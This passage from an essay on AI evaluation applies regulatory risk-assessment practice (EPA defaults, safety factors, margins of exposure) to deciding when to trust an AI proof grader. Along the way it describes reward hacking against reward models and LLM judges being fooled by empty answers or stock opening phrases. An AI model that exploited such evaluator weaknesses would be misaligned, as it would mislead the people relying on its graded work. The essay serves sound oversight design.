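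In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tested this with a gold reward model like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained several proxy reward models that differed only in their random starting values, and scored each answer by the lowest proxy score or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-N sampling, these cautious scores almost eliminated the fall in true quality, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it.

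In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores once a policy had trained against one of them. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, rather than only fine-tuned separately. But even these ensembles didn't stop reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors. A policy that exploits a shared error gets a high score from every member, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

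These experiments used models that are now old and small, but newer judges also share errors. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine frontier judges carried about two effective votes. In other words, their combined verdict was about as informative as that of two independent judges. A standard formula for k equally correlated votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes when r is about 0.44.

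Suppose that each of nine judges accepts 10% of wrong proofs, and that the developer follows the majority. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority would accept only 0.09% of wrong proofs. With a correlation of 0.44 between their errors, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) puts the figure at about 7.5%, only a quarter fewer than a single judge would accept. Requiring all nine to accept would lower the rate to about 0.9%, still far above the one in a billion expected from independent errors, and the panel would also reject more correct proofs.

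Attacks on judges suggest one source of the correlation. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, although different companies built the two models. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Adding Qwen to a panel that already contains Llama would therefore give little protection against this trick.

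Adding a different kind of checker may help more than adding another judge of the same kind. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, verifiers that write out their reasoning were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, but verifiers trained only to output a score resisted them. A checker that translates part of a proof into a formal language would probably make different mistakes from either. Disagreement is also useful evidence, since answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly wrong. A developer could send those answers to a mathematician instead of letting the majority decide.

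Before counting votes, the developer should measure how much the graders' errors overlap on proofs already known to be wrong. If two graders each accept 62 of the 1,000 wrong proofs at level 5 and their errors are independent, they should both accept about four of the same proofs. If they both accept 40 of the same proofs, the second grader catches only 22 of the 62 that the first one missed. The overlap could be even larger at level 8, where both may lack the mathematics needed to spot a mistake.

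## Choosing a default assumption and the evidence needed to leave it

When several curves fit the data but disagree beyond it, the developer must still decide whether to use the evaluator there. The proof grader, for example, might accept 8.5% or 40.7% of wrong proofs at level 8, depending on the curve. Regulators prepare for such cases by adopting defaults, assumptions they will use whenever the evidence doesn't settle a question. EPA's straight line from the starting point down to zero dose is a default, and so is its assumption that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can cause it in people.

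A default lets an agency finish an assessment when data are missing and leads it to treat similar chemicals alike. In the 1994 report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, a committee of the National Academies warned that without uniform guidelines, officials might choose models based on whether regulating a substance seemed politically feasible.

A default also assigns the burden of proof. If the default is a straight line, a company that believes its product is harmless at low doses has to produce the evidence. If the default were a threshold, the agency would have to demonstrate harm at doses where no study is large enough to detect it. Often neither side can prove its case, so the default decides the outcome.

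### Evidence and the cost of error

How strong the evidence should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the grader is good enough at level 8, H the harm from using it if it isn't, and B the benefit lost by refusing to use it if it is. The expected loss is (1 − p)H from using the grader and pB from refusing, so using it is the better choice when

p > H / (H + B)

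If H is nine times B, the developer should be at least 90% sure before using the grader. If H and B are equal, 50% is enough. For a grader that only sorts drafts for a human editor, H might be a quarter of B, and then the developer needs to be only 20% sure.

Regulators rarely write this calculation down, and p is often little more than a judgement. The formula is still useful because it separates how likely a default is to be wrong from how bad each kind of mistake would be. People tend to argue about the two together, although scientists can study the first and have no special authority over the second.

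### The Red Book and EPA's 1986 guidelines

By the early 1980s, US agencies were producing very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different assumptions. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay on what AI policy can learn from environmental health, describes lawsuits from industry and public interest groups, and open disagreement among scientific advisers. Congress wanted an independent study of the problem, and in 1983 the National Research Council produced one, known as the Red Book.

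The Red Book committee argued that every risk assessment has gaps that science can't yet fill, and that agencies should write down in advance how they will fill them. It also distinguished risk assessment, which estimates a harm and how certain the estimate is, from risk management, which decides what to do about the harm. The committee wanted to stop officials from adjusting the science to suit a decision or presenting a decision as though science had dictated it, but it didn't want to move the assessors to a separate agency.

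Risk assessment can't be fully separated from policy, because an agency that would rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it is making a policy choice within the assessment. The Red Book acknowledged this and asked agencies to make such choices openly.

EPA responded with new cancer guidelines in 1986. EPA's *Proposed Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1996) acknowledged that the 1986 guidelines contained a number of defaults but didn't discuss how to depart from one, and that assessors seldom did. The 1996 proposal also replaced the 1986 procedure for low doses, a version of the multistage curve, with a straight line. The two gave similar numbers, but EPA thought the older procedure created "an appearance of specific knowledge and sophistication unwarranted for a default." A developer who reports that a grader will accept 14.9% of wrong proofs at level 8 can create the same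 impression.

### Two views of caution in 1994

The 1994 committee supported EPA's use of defaults. It asked the agency to identify each one, explain the science and policy behind it, and say what would justify leaving it. But its members couldn't agree on how much evidence EPA should need before leaving a default, so the report included two opposing essays.

In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, risk assessment specialist Adam Finkel proposed that EPA identify the models that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible and adopt the one that tends to give the highest risk estimate. EPA would switch to a less cautious model only when experts generally agreed that the existing default was no longer plausible.

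Part of Finkel's argument is mathematical. Suppose the middle estimate of a risk is X, and the true value could easily be ten times higher or lower. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of ten, then

average risk = X × e^((ln 10)² / 2) ≈ 14X

The average is far above the middle estimate because the high possible values raise it much more than the low ones reduce it. The 90th percentile is about 19X, not much higher than the average, so even an official who wants to balance overestimates against underestimates should use a number near the cautious end.

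This argument is weaker for evaluators, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the middle estimate of the proof grader's error rate is 15%, at least half the probability lies at or below 15%, so the average can't exceed 57.5%. That is about four times the middle estimate, compared with 14 times in Finkel's example.

Finkel also argued that researchers put more money and effort into showing that risk estimates are too high than into showing that they are too low. An agency that starts from a cautious default can therefore expect research to correct it, whereas one that starts from a middle estimate may never learn that its estimate was too low. AI developers have a similar incentive to look for evidence that they can use an evaluator more widely.

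In their reply, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, Roger McClellan and Warner North accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but objected to making caution part of the test for leaving one. They argued that this made the test so hard to pass that companies and scientists would have little reason to do the research. They thought scientists should judge alternatives by plausibility, and officials should add any caution afterwards, when deciding what to do.

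They also objected to reporting one cautious number. If experts think there is a probability p that a substance is harmless and 1 − p that it carries a high risk X, they wanted the official to be told both possibilities and their probabilities, rather than only X or only the average. Both sides used a trip to the airport as an example. Finkel pointed out that a sensible traveller allows extra time, because missing the plane is worse than waiting for it. McClellan and North answered that the traveller would rather know that the drive usually takes 30 minutes and has less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour.

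McClellan and North are right about reporting, since nobody can weigh a risk properly from a single number. But their test for leaving a default is to choose whichever assumption is more plausible. In the formula above, that means requiring p to exceed 50%, which suits a case where the two mistakes are about equally bad. In reply to the suggestion that officials could add caution later, Finkel also made the good point that they can't know how much to add unless someone has first worked out what the cautious models predict.

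### From filling gaps to "clearly superior"

EPA declined to adopt either view as a formal test. Its 1996 proposal said that assessors should use the default when data were missing or inadequate, and the alternative when the data made it the more reasonable choice. If the data supported both about equally, assessors should present both. EPA refused to write a checklist because assessments vary too much and assessors might fill it in by rote.

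The final 2005 guidelines went further by having assessors begin with a critical analysis of all the relevant evidence and use a default only if an important gap remains. EPA kept its policy that defaults should protect health, so that its estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Summary Response to Public Comments*, the agency said the change "obviates a direct response" to people who had asked for criteria for leaving defaults. That is hard to accept, because assessors who begin with the evidence still have to decide when it is good enough to make the default unnecessary.

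Another National Academies committee made this criticism in *Science and Decisions* in 2009. It warned that if assessors must examine all the relevant data before using a default, they may have to work through thousands of references for some chemicals, which would leave assessments more open to challenge and delay. One member objected to contrasting defaults with data, because most of EPA's defaults rest on a large body of research about many chemicals. An assessor who uses a default is relying on that research, so the choice is between two ways of interpreting the data.

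The committee recommended that EPA replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. It compared this standard to proof beyond reasonable doubt but advised against turning it into a number. To be reported alongside the default, an alternative needs only to be comparably plausible under the committee's recommendations. An official can then see what would follow if the default were wrong, without abandoning it.

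The committee also wanted specific criteria for each kind of default, and EPA had already shown that this was possible. In 1991 the agency set out when assessors could disregard certain kidney tumours in male rats, in enough detail for a company to know which experiments to run. These rats make a protein that some chemicals cause to build up in the kidney, where it damages cells and leads to tumours. To set the tumours aside, assessors needed evidence of enlarged droplets in the kidney cells, proof that the droplets contained this protein, and signs of the damage that normally follows. They also needed evidence that this process was largely responsible for the tumours, such as an absence of kidney tumours in female rats and mice.

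Finally, the committee criticised what it called missing defaults, assumptions that an agency makes without saying so. EPA mostly treated inadequately tested chemicals as though they posed no risk worth regulating. A developer who uses a grader on level 8 problems because nobody has reported a failure there makes the same assumption about the grader.

### Chloroform and the zero goal

Chloroform forms in tap water when chlorine reacts with plant matter. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a goal for each contaminant it regulates. For carcinogens the goal was usually zero, on the assumption that no dose is safe. But evidence had accumulated that chloroform caused tumours in rodents only at doses high enough to kill liver or kidney cells and make the surviving cells multiply to replace them. A scientific panel EPA convened concluded that chloroform would not cause cancer below a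 certain dose.

In early 1998, EPA appeared to accept this conclusion and a goal of 300 parts per billion, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), but in December it set the goal at zero. One of its reasons, according to the court's opinion in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Envt'l Protection Agency*, was that it needed to consult its Science Advisory Board, whose report would arrive only after the rule's legal deadline. An industry group sued, and in March 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPA had broken its duty to use the best available evidence. EPA then removed the zero goal.

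The court didn't reject zero as a default. It had earlier upheld a zero goal for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, as Environmental Law Reporter's *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA* records. In a case about radioactive contaminants in drinking water, the D.C. Circuit (2003) found that EPA had used the best available science. EPA lost the chloroform case because it had already accepted the evidence for a threshold and then acted as if it hadn't. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on how much evidence an agency should require before accepting a threshold. It may even encourage an agency to put off accepting new evidence until it is ready to act on it.

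Leaving the zero default also made other assumptions more important. Once EPA accepted a threshold, it could calculate a goal from a safe daily dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, for a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day:

goal = 0.01 × 70 × (share of exposure allotted to drinking water) / 2

With a share of 80%, the result is 0.28 milligrams per litre, which EPA rounded to 300 parts per billion. In 2006 the agency used a share of 20% and set the goal at 70 parts per billion. So a fairly obscure assumption about where people get their chloroform changed the goal about fourfold, after the dispute over the threshold had ended. The change didn't directly affect what people drank, because the goal isn't enforceable. The binding limit, 80 parts per billion for chloroform and three related chemicals combined, stayed the same.

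### Formaldehyde and the detailed model

Formaldehyde, a gas used to make wood panels, causes nasal tumours in rats at high concentrations. McClellan and North used it as their main example of science improving on a default. EPA's default method gave an upper estimate of 0.016 for the lifetime cancer risk from breathing 1 part per million. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde bound to DNA in the nasal tissue of rats, and the estimate fell to 0.0028. Measurements from monkeys lowered it further to 0.00033, about a fiftieth of the original.

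McClellan ran the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, which chemical companies largely funded. Its scientists later built a much more detailed model, and Conolly and colleagues published the human version in 2004. It simulated airflow to estimate the dose reaching each part of the nose, then modeled how normal cells could mutate into intermediate cells, which could divide, die, or mutate again into cancer cells. The model predicted negligible cancer risk at the concentrations people ordinarily breathe.

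In 2008, Crump and colleagues tested how robust this prediction was. Conolly and colleagues had compared the exposed rats with untreated rats from a large collection of earlier studies. When Crump and colleagues used only untreated rats from earlier inhalation studies, the estimated human risk rose 50-fold. When they used only untreated rats from the formaldehyde experiments, the model gave no upper limit on the risk. They also slightly changed the rates at which intermediate cells divide and die, which nobody had measured. The altered models fitted the data equally well, but their risk estimates ranged from below zero to 10,000 times the figure that Conolly and colleagues had called conservative.

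Small changes can have such large effects because cell growth compounds. If a group of intermediate cells grows at a net rate g per year, its expected size after t years is proportional to e^(gt). For illustration, raising g by 0.1 makes the group e^5, or about 150, times larger after 50 years, and raising g by 0.2 makes the group about 22,000 times larger. The model included far more biology than a straight line, but its answer still depended on a number the modelers had to assume.

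The same could happen with an explanation of why an evaluator makes mistakes. The earlier argument about proof length, for example, is good only if the developer has measured how quickly errors increase with length. A reviewer can test the argument by changing each unmeasured quantity within a reasonable range and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

EPA eventually set the detailed model aside for estimating human risk. Its final assessment, published in August 2024, drew a straight line from data on exposed workers. That line gives a lifetime cancer risk of roughly 0.01 at 1 part per million, close to the 0.016 that McClellan and North had presented as outdated 30 years earlier. In December 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to stop using the line for formaldehyde and to treat a concentration low enough to prevent irritation of the eyes and airways as low enough to protect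 against cancer too. The agency cited outside reviewers who had criticised the linear approach, but no discovery about formaldehyde in those 16 months was large enough to explain the reversal. The 2026 essay describes a further proposed rule that would weaken the methods behind EPA's regulation of chemicals, including formaldehyde.

### Who controls the default

The 2024 formaldehyde assessment came from EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). By 2005, the IRIS database held information on the health effects of over 500 chemicals (EPA, *Questions and Answers*, 2005). *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that EPA's deputy administrator told the agency in a memo to stop using IRIS and let its policy offices assess chemicals themselves. Chris Frey, who led EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that science should inform the agency's decisions,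 and that under this plan the decisions would inform the science. The essay concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and can do so without making a political claim.

McClellan and North made nearly the same complaint in 1994, from the opposing side. They wrote that if an assessment gives only one number, the people who choose its cautious assumptions determine policy, leaving little for the officials who are supposed to decide it. Agencies also have a legal reason to present policy choices as science, since courts tend to defer more to their technical expertise than to their preferences.

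Critics of cautious defaults also argue that caution has drawbacks. Saccharin nearly disappeared from American shops because of a rule that applied regardless of dose. The 2009 committee gave the example of fish, which are nutritious but contain pollutants such as mercury. If an agency overstates the risk from the pollutants but estimates the benefits accurately, it may discourage people from eating food that would make them healthier. People disagree about how much EPA's defaults overstate risk in general. The committee found that estimates from animal studies broadly agreed with those from human studies, and that some of the animal estimates were too low.

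The complaint about control is fair whichever side makes it, but an official can't always change a default by ordering the change. The White House told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model, but the commission kept the model in its 2026 proposal because it found no alternative ready to replace it.

### What AI rules already require

An AI developer often has more control than EPA does, since the same company may both test an evaluator and decide where to use it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* notes that when a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much the choice of evaluation method determined the answer in advance. The essay recommends the Red Book's remedy of separating measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. For the proof grader, one team could report the error rates and the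 plausible curves, and someone with no stake in that team's work could decide how many wrong proofs are tolerable.

Two well-known AI documents help a reviewer find out an evaluator's tested range, but neither specifies what the reviewer should assume beyond it or how much evidence should change that assumption. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, recommends that organisations document the limits on how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions of its development. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy they have tested and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, although a grader used only inside a company may not count as high-risk.

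The three defaults discussed below are proposals for filling that gap.

### Comparing the grader with fallible people

A default that sends work to people is only as good as those people. Suppose the developer has 1,000 proofs for level 8 problems, of which 200 are correct. The grader accepts every correct proof and 14.9% of the wrong ones, as the quadratic curve predicts. A mathematician needs five hours per proof, and also accepts every correct proof but misses the error in 10% of wrong ones. (The mathematician's figures are invented.) If the grader and the mathematicians make their mistakes independently, the results are:

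| Who checks the proofs | Hours of expert time | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The grader alone | 0 | 119 |
| Mathematicians alone | 5,000 | 80 |
| Mathematicians, reading only what the grader accepts | about 1,600 | 12 |

Replacing the grader with mathematicians prevents only about a third of the mistakes and takes 5,000 hours. Using both works much better. Even if every wrong proof the mathematicians accepted was one the grader had also accepted, using both would let through 80 wrong proofs, the same number as using mathematicians alone, in about a third of the time.

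This result depends on the mathematicians reading as carefully as they would without the grader. If they relax because a proof has already passed one check, they will miss more errors. The developer can test for this by slipping in proofs known to be wrong. The grader may also reject correct proofs, as many evaluators do on hard problems. If it rejected half of them, the developer would lose 100 correct proofs that the mathematicians would have accepted.

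### Trusted until shown to fail

Under this default, the developer may use the grader at level 8 until someone shows that it fails there. The developer gains most, because it pays for no expert time and can start immediately. People who rely on the accepted proofs bear the risk, and in the example 37% of those proofs would be wrong.

The default also discourages testing. A developer who already has permission to use the grader has nothing to gain from testing it at level 7 and could lose that permission. Outsiders may want to run the test, but they often lack access to the grader or the money to pay mathematicians.

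Human error makes it harder to show that the grader has failed. If mathematicians wrongly find fault with 5% of correct proofs, an audit of 100 accepted proofs will report about five errors even when the grader has made none. The developer can then dismiss a small number of reported errors as the auditors' mistakes. But trusting the grader by default has an advantage where people are worse than the grader. If mathematicians missed 20% of wrong proofs at level 8 and the grader missed fewer, replacing the grader with them would let more wrong proofs through.

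A default of trust gives the developer little reason to look for failures, so modest evidence should be enough to abandon it. Either a significant rise in errors just past the tested range or a few proofs that the grader accepted and two mathematicians independently found to be wrong should be enough. The default is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when the grader only decides which drafts an editor reads first.

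### Untrusted beyond the starting point

This default puts the burden of proof on the developer. Above the starting point of level 3.8, the grader's approval counts only where someone has measured its error rate and found it tolerable. The developer could use the grader at levels 4 and 5 if a 6.2% error rate is acceptable, but a mathematician would have to approve every proof at level 8.

The default protects users and gives the developer a good reason to test harder problems, because each successful test extends what the developer may do with the grader. In the example, it takes about 1,600 hours of expert time if the developer still uses the grader as a first filter. A stricter default that ignored the grader would take 5,000 hours and probably let more wrong proofs through. Large companies can pay for this work more easily than small ones, and where no qualified person is available, the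 default means not attempting the task.

To leave this default, a developer should have to meet criteria published in advance, as EPA's were for the rat kidney tumours. The reviewer might, for instance, require 95% confidence that the grader accepts fewer than 10% of wrong proofs. In a test with 200 wrong proofs at level 7, the grader could then accept no more than 12. It would probably fail, since even the straight line predicts about 15 acceptances. Passing would justify trusting the grader only up to level 7. The test proofs should also come from the strongest available writer and, if the developer plans to use the grader in training, from the policy that has trained against it.

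A convincing explanation of the grader's errors could reduce the number of tests needed at each new level. Given the experience with formaldehyde, though, the explanation shouldn't replace those tests unless the developer has measured the quantities it depends on.

### Assumed to worsen at the steepest measured rate

A compromise is to let the developer extrapolate, but only pessimistically. The proof grader's error rate rose fastest between levels 4 and 5, by 2.2 percentage points, and continuing at that rate gives the 12.8% at level 8 mentioned earlier. The developer could then use the grader wherever the projected rate is tolerable, and reviewers would have a definite number they could recalculate.

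The number is less cautious than it seems, because any straight-line extrapolation will be too low if errors keep accelerating. The rule also needs a definition of "rate", which could mean a growth factor rather than a fixed increase. The share of wrong proofs accepted grew by a factor of 1.55 between levels 4 and 5, and three more increases by that factor would bring it to 23%.

Developers could also benefit from testing less. If the proof grader's developer had stopped at level 4, the steepest measured rise would have been 1.2 points per level, and the projection for level 8 would have been 8.8% instead of 12.8%. A grader with no observed errors would get a projected error rate of zero at every level, however few proofs it had graded. The rule would therefore need to use upper confidence limits on the measured rates and cap the extrapolation at perhaps one level past the highest level tested.

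Mistakes in the mathematicians' verdicts have a large effect because the projection multiplies them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 level 5 proofs they marked wrong were actually correct, and the grader accepted all 20. The true error rate at level 5 would be 4.3%, the steepest rise would be the 1.2 points between levels 3 and 4, and the projection for level 8 would fall to 7.9%. If the mathematicians had instead marked 20 wrong proofs as correct, and the grader had accepted those too, the projection would rise to about 20%. Having a second mathematician check the hardest tested level would therefore help more than adding proofs at the easy ones.

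A developer who wants to assume a slower rise than this default should have to meet the "clearly superior" standard, with measurements at level 6 or higher that fall well below the projection. A reviewer who suspects a faster rise should need much less evidence. Any steeper curve that fits the data about as well should appear beside the projection. If that curve would change the decision, the developer should keep people checking the accepted proofs until tests rule it out.

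## Setting safety margins and limits on use

A default tells a regulator which curve to assume, but someone still has to decide how much of a substance people may take in, or where a developer may use an evaluator. For harms other than cancer, regulators usually divide the starting point by a safety factor, which they now mostly call an uncertainty factor. *Current practice and recommendations* gives the traditional formula:

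acceptable daily dose = starting point / (10 × 10)

Dividing the safe animal dose by ten allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and dividing by ten again allows for some people being more sensitive than the average person. If rats show no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram a day, the limit for people is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 3.5 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult.

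### Where the two tens came from

Two FDA scientists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed a safety factor of 100 in 1954. They chose the number arbitrarily, according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013). An international committee on food additives adopted it a few years later, expecting it to cover differences between species, illness among consumers, errors in estimating what people eat, and additives that strengthen one another's effects. Regulators did not come to treat the 100 as ten times ten until the 1970s and early 1980s. They stopped counting on it to cover mixtures of chemicals but kept it at 100.

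In 1994 a World Health Organization programme split each factor of ten again. The ten for differences between species became 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical, times 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react. The ten for differences among people became 3.16 times 3.16 for the same two parts. Regulators can replace any of these parts with a measurement. If rats and people turn out to differ by a factor of only 1.5 in how they absorb and remove a chemical, the total falls from 100 to 1.5 × 2.5 × 10, or 37.5. If they differ by a factor of 8, it rises to 200.

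The toxicologist Andrew Renwick, who devised an earlier version of this scheme, chose parts that multiplied to the existing safety factor of 100. He wrote that adopting the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". So the parts don't independently support the total.

### Whether ten is enough

A safety factor of ten is often too small to cover differences between species. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Body size explains much of this, because small animals process most chemicals faster. The usual size correction for mice is a factor of 7, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 (10/7) for all other differences between mice and people. But the patients were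 seriously ill and usually received the drugs by injection, so the comparison may be a poor guide to chemicals in food.

Defenders of the two tenfold safety factors reply that a chemical is unlikely to need the full ten both for differences between species and for differences between people. How cautious the combined factor of 100 is depends on how widely chemicals vary. If each difference is threefold for a typical chemical and tenfold or more for one chemical in 20, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then 100 is enough for 99% of chemicals. But in another set of cancer drugs, the toxic dose for mice was typically 8 times the tolerable dose for patients, and for one drug in 20 it was at least 51 times. With those figures for the species difference, 100 is enough for only about 86% of chemicals.

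*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* defends the tenfold uncertainty factor for differences between people. People's sensitivity can vary by a factor of hundreds, but regulators start from the more sensitive part of that range, so the tenfold factor has less variation left to cover. This argument is fair when the data include sensitive people, but weaker when the data come from healthy, closely related rats.

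EFSA, the European food agency, kept the factor of 100 in October 2026. Its *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends that international experts re-examine the number, since agencies around the world use it and EFSA can't sensibly change it alone. The evidence is better for a smaller factor of 2, which regulators apply when animals received a chemical for about 90 days instead of most of their lives. Researchers have compared short and long studies of many chemicals, and the no-effect dose in the short studies is typically one to two times the no-effect dose in the long ones. Nobody has a similar collection of paired tests for evaluators, for example at levels 5 and 8.

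### The margin of exposure

EFSA generally assumes that a chemical which causes cancer by damaging DNA has no safe dose, so it doesn't set an acceptable one. Until 2005 its advice was to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which gave officials no way to decide which chemical to deal with first. EFSA then adopted a ratio:

margin of exposure = starting point / estimated human exposure

The starting point is preferably the lower confidence limit on the 10% dose. If that limit is 2 milligrams per kilogram a day and people take in 0.0001, dividing the first by the second gives a margin of 20,000. EFSA regards a margin of 10,000 or more as of low concern. *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) explains how the agency arrived at 10,000. EFSA multiplied the usual factor of 100 by another 100 because people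 differ in how well they repair DNA, and because the starting point is a dose that already causes tumours and nobody knows the curve below it. The statement adds that the margin is not itself a measure of risk, and that officials may still reduce exposure when the margin exceeds 10,000.

### The straight line inside the margin

Although EFSA doesn't present the margin as a risk, anyone can convert it into one by choosing a curve. EPA's default line is risk = 0.1 × dose / L, where L is the starting point. At a dose of L/10,000,

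risk = 0.1 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

So dividing the 10% dose by 10,000 gives exactly the dose that a straight line gives for a risk of one in 100,000, as Gold, Gaylor and Slone (2003), in *Comparison of cancer risk estimates*, point out. Other curves give other risks at the same dose. If risk is proportional to the dose raised to the power k, then

risk = 0.1 × (1/10,000)^k

| How risk rises with dose | k | Risk at a margin of 10,000 |
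|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the dose | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In a straight line | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| With the square of the dose | 2 | 1 in a billion |

An official who calls a margin of 10,000 safe is therefore assuming that the true risk at low doses isn't much higher than a straight line would predict. That may well be right, but the assumption is easier to miss in a margin than in EPA's method, where it is explicit.

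Gold and colleagues also arrive at 10,000 differently, by multiplying four factors of ten, one each for differences between species, differences between people, starting at a dose that causes tumours, and children. Two different lists of reasons lead to the same round number, which suggests that habit had some influence on it. EPA once proposed 3,000 instead, because a chemical is unlikely to need all four factors at once. Under straight-line extrapolation, this change raises the risk to about 3 in 100,000.

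### Why difficulty can't be divided by ten

The proof grader's starting point is level 3.8. Dividing that by a safety factor of ten gives level 0.38, which doesn't exist because it is below the easiest level. On the alternative numbering used earlier, where each level x becomes (x − 1)², the starting point is 7.84. Dividing that by ten gives 0.784, which corresponds to level 1.9 on the original scale. The same safety factor therefore either rules out any use of the grader or allows it on routine exercises, depending on how someone numbered the levels.

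The research problems are at level 8, which is also above the starting point of 3.8, so the "margin of exposure" would be 3.8/8, or less than one half.

A safety factor applied to the error rate has a definite meaning, but no record of past extrapolations shows how large a factor would be enough. If the developer doubled the projected 14.9% at level 8, they would plan for 29.8%, but the exponential curve, which also fits the data, predicts 40.7%. Limits on how the developer uses the evaluator are easier to justify.

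### Caps on training pressure

Unlike difficulty, training pressure has a true zero, so fractions of it mean something. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N sampling, a developer who stops at a fraction f of the distance to the peak in true quality gets this share of the maximum gain:

2f − f²

Stopping halfway to the peak, on the formula's distance scale, keeps 75% of the gain whatever the coefficients are. In the invented example, where the peak came at 147 answers per question, halfway is about six answers. A safety factor of two therefore sacrifices fairly little, provided the developer has some idea where the peak is. Coste and colleagues' results with a small penalty on divergence support limits of this kind.

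However, a cap on the KL divergence limits how much the policy changes but not which changes it makes. If 10% of a policy's answers initially contain a flaw that fools the evaluator, a cap of 1, the halfway point in the example, still allows the flaw to spread to about 69% of answers.

### Stopping when audited quality falls

The developer can watch for the peak during training instead of guessing where it will be. Mathematicians read a random batch of the policy's proofs at regular intervals. If the share of correct proofs drops by more than an amount fixed in advance, the developer stops training and returns to an earlier saved version. This catches a harmful exploit regardless of the divergence at which it appears.

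The main weakness of these checks is delay. If 60% of proofs are correct, a drop between two batches must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant with 100 proofs per batch, or about 6 points with 400. Checks can also come too late. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the near-miss fault took over in about 50 training steps. More frequent checks shorten the delay, but they take more work and give more false alarms. If nothing is wrong, ten independent checks at the 5% significance level still have a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm.

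### Abstaining on uncertain cases

An evaluator can also decline to judge and pass a case to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to decide when it should. They measured how confident a language-model judge was on comparisons that people had labelled, and set a threshold above which the judge agreed with people at a chosen rate. Cases below the threshold went to a stronger judge, and the system abstained if no judge was confident enough. On a set of chatbot answers where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging nearly 80% of cases.

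The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set on level 5 proofs gives no guarantee at level 8, where the grader may give wrong grades with high confidence.

### Auditing a fixed share

A random audit can catch mistakes that the evaluator misses. If people read 100 out of every 1,000 accepted answers, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one error when 5% of accepted answers are wrong, and a 63% chance when 1% are. If they find errors, the developer can stop using the evaluator or audit more heavily.

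An audit catches errors only in the answers that people read, so reading a tenth of the accepted answers removes at most about a tenth of the errors among them. A developer who expects many errors needs to do more than audit a sample.

### The decision at level 8

Suppose the developer receives 1,000 proofs for level 8 problems, and only 5% are correct. The grader accepts 80% of the correct ones, or 40 out of 50, along with some of the 950 wrong ones. As in the earlier example, a mathematician takes five hours to read a proof and misses the error in 10% of wrong proofs. The developer wants at most 10% of the proofs it finally approves to be wrong.

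| | Line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 8.5% | 14.9% | 40.7% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 81 | 142 | 387 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 33% | 22% | 9% |
| Share to read, if readers never miss an error | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Wrong proofs left after one reading of all | 8 | 14 | 39 |
| Wrong proofs left after two readings | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Hours for both readings | 840 | 1,180 | 2,530 |

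On every curve, even perfect readers would have to read nearly all the accepted proofs, so auditing 10% or 50% of them is far too little. Realistic readers miss some errors, so one reading isn't enough either. On the linear curve, it leaves 8 wrong proofs and 40 correct ones, so 17% are wrong. A second mathematician has to read whatever the first one approves. This lowers the share of wrong proofs to between 2% and 9% if the two readers miss different errors, but doesn't help if they miss the same ones.

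The choice of curve therefore changes the amount of work but not the rule. The grader is still worth using as a filter, even though it rejects 10 correct proofs, because reading the proofs twice without it would take about 5,700 hours. It would be much worse as a training reward, since between 67% and 91% of its rewards at level 8 would go to wrong proofs. It is sensible not to use it for training at that level until it improves.

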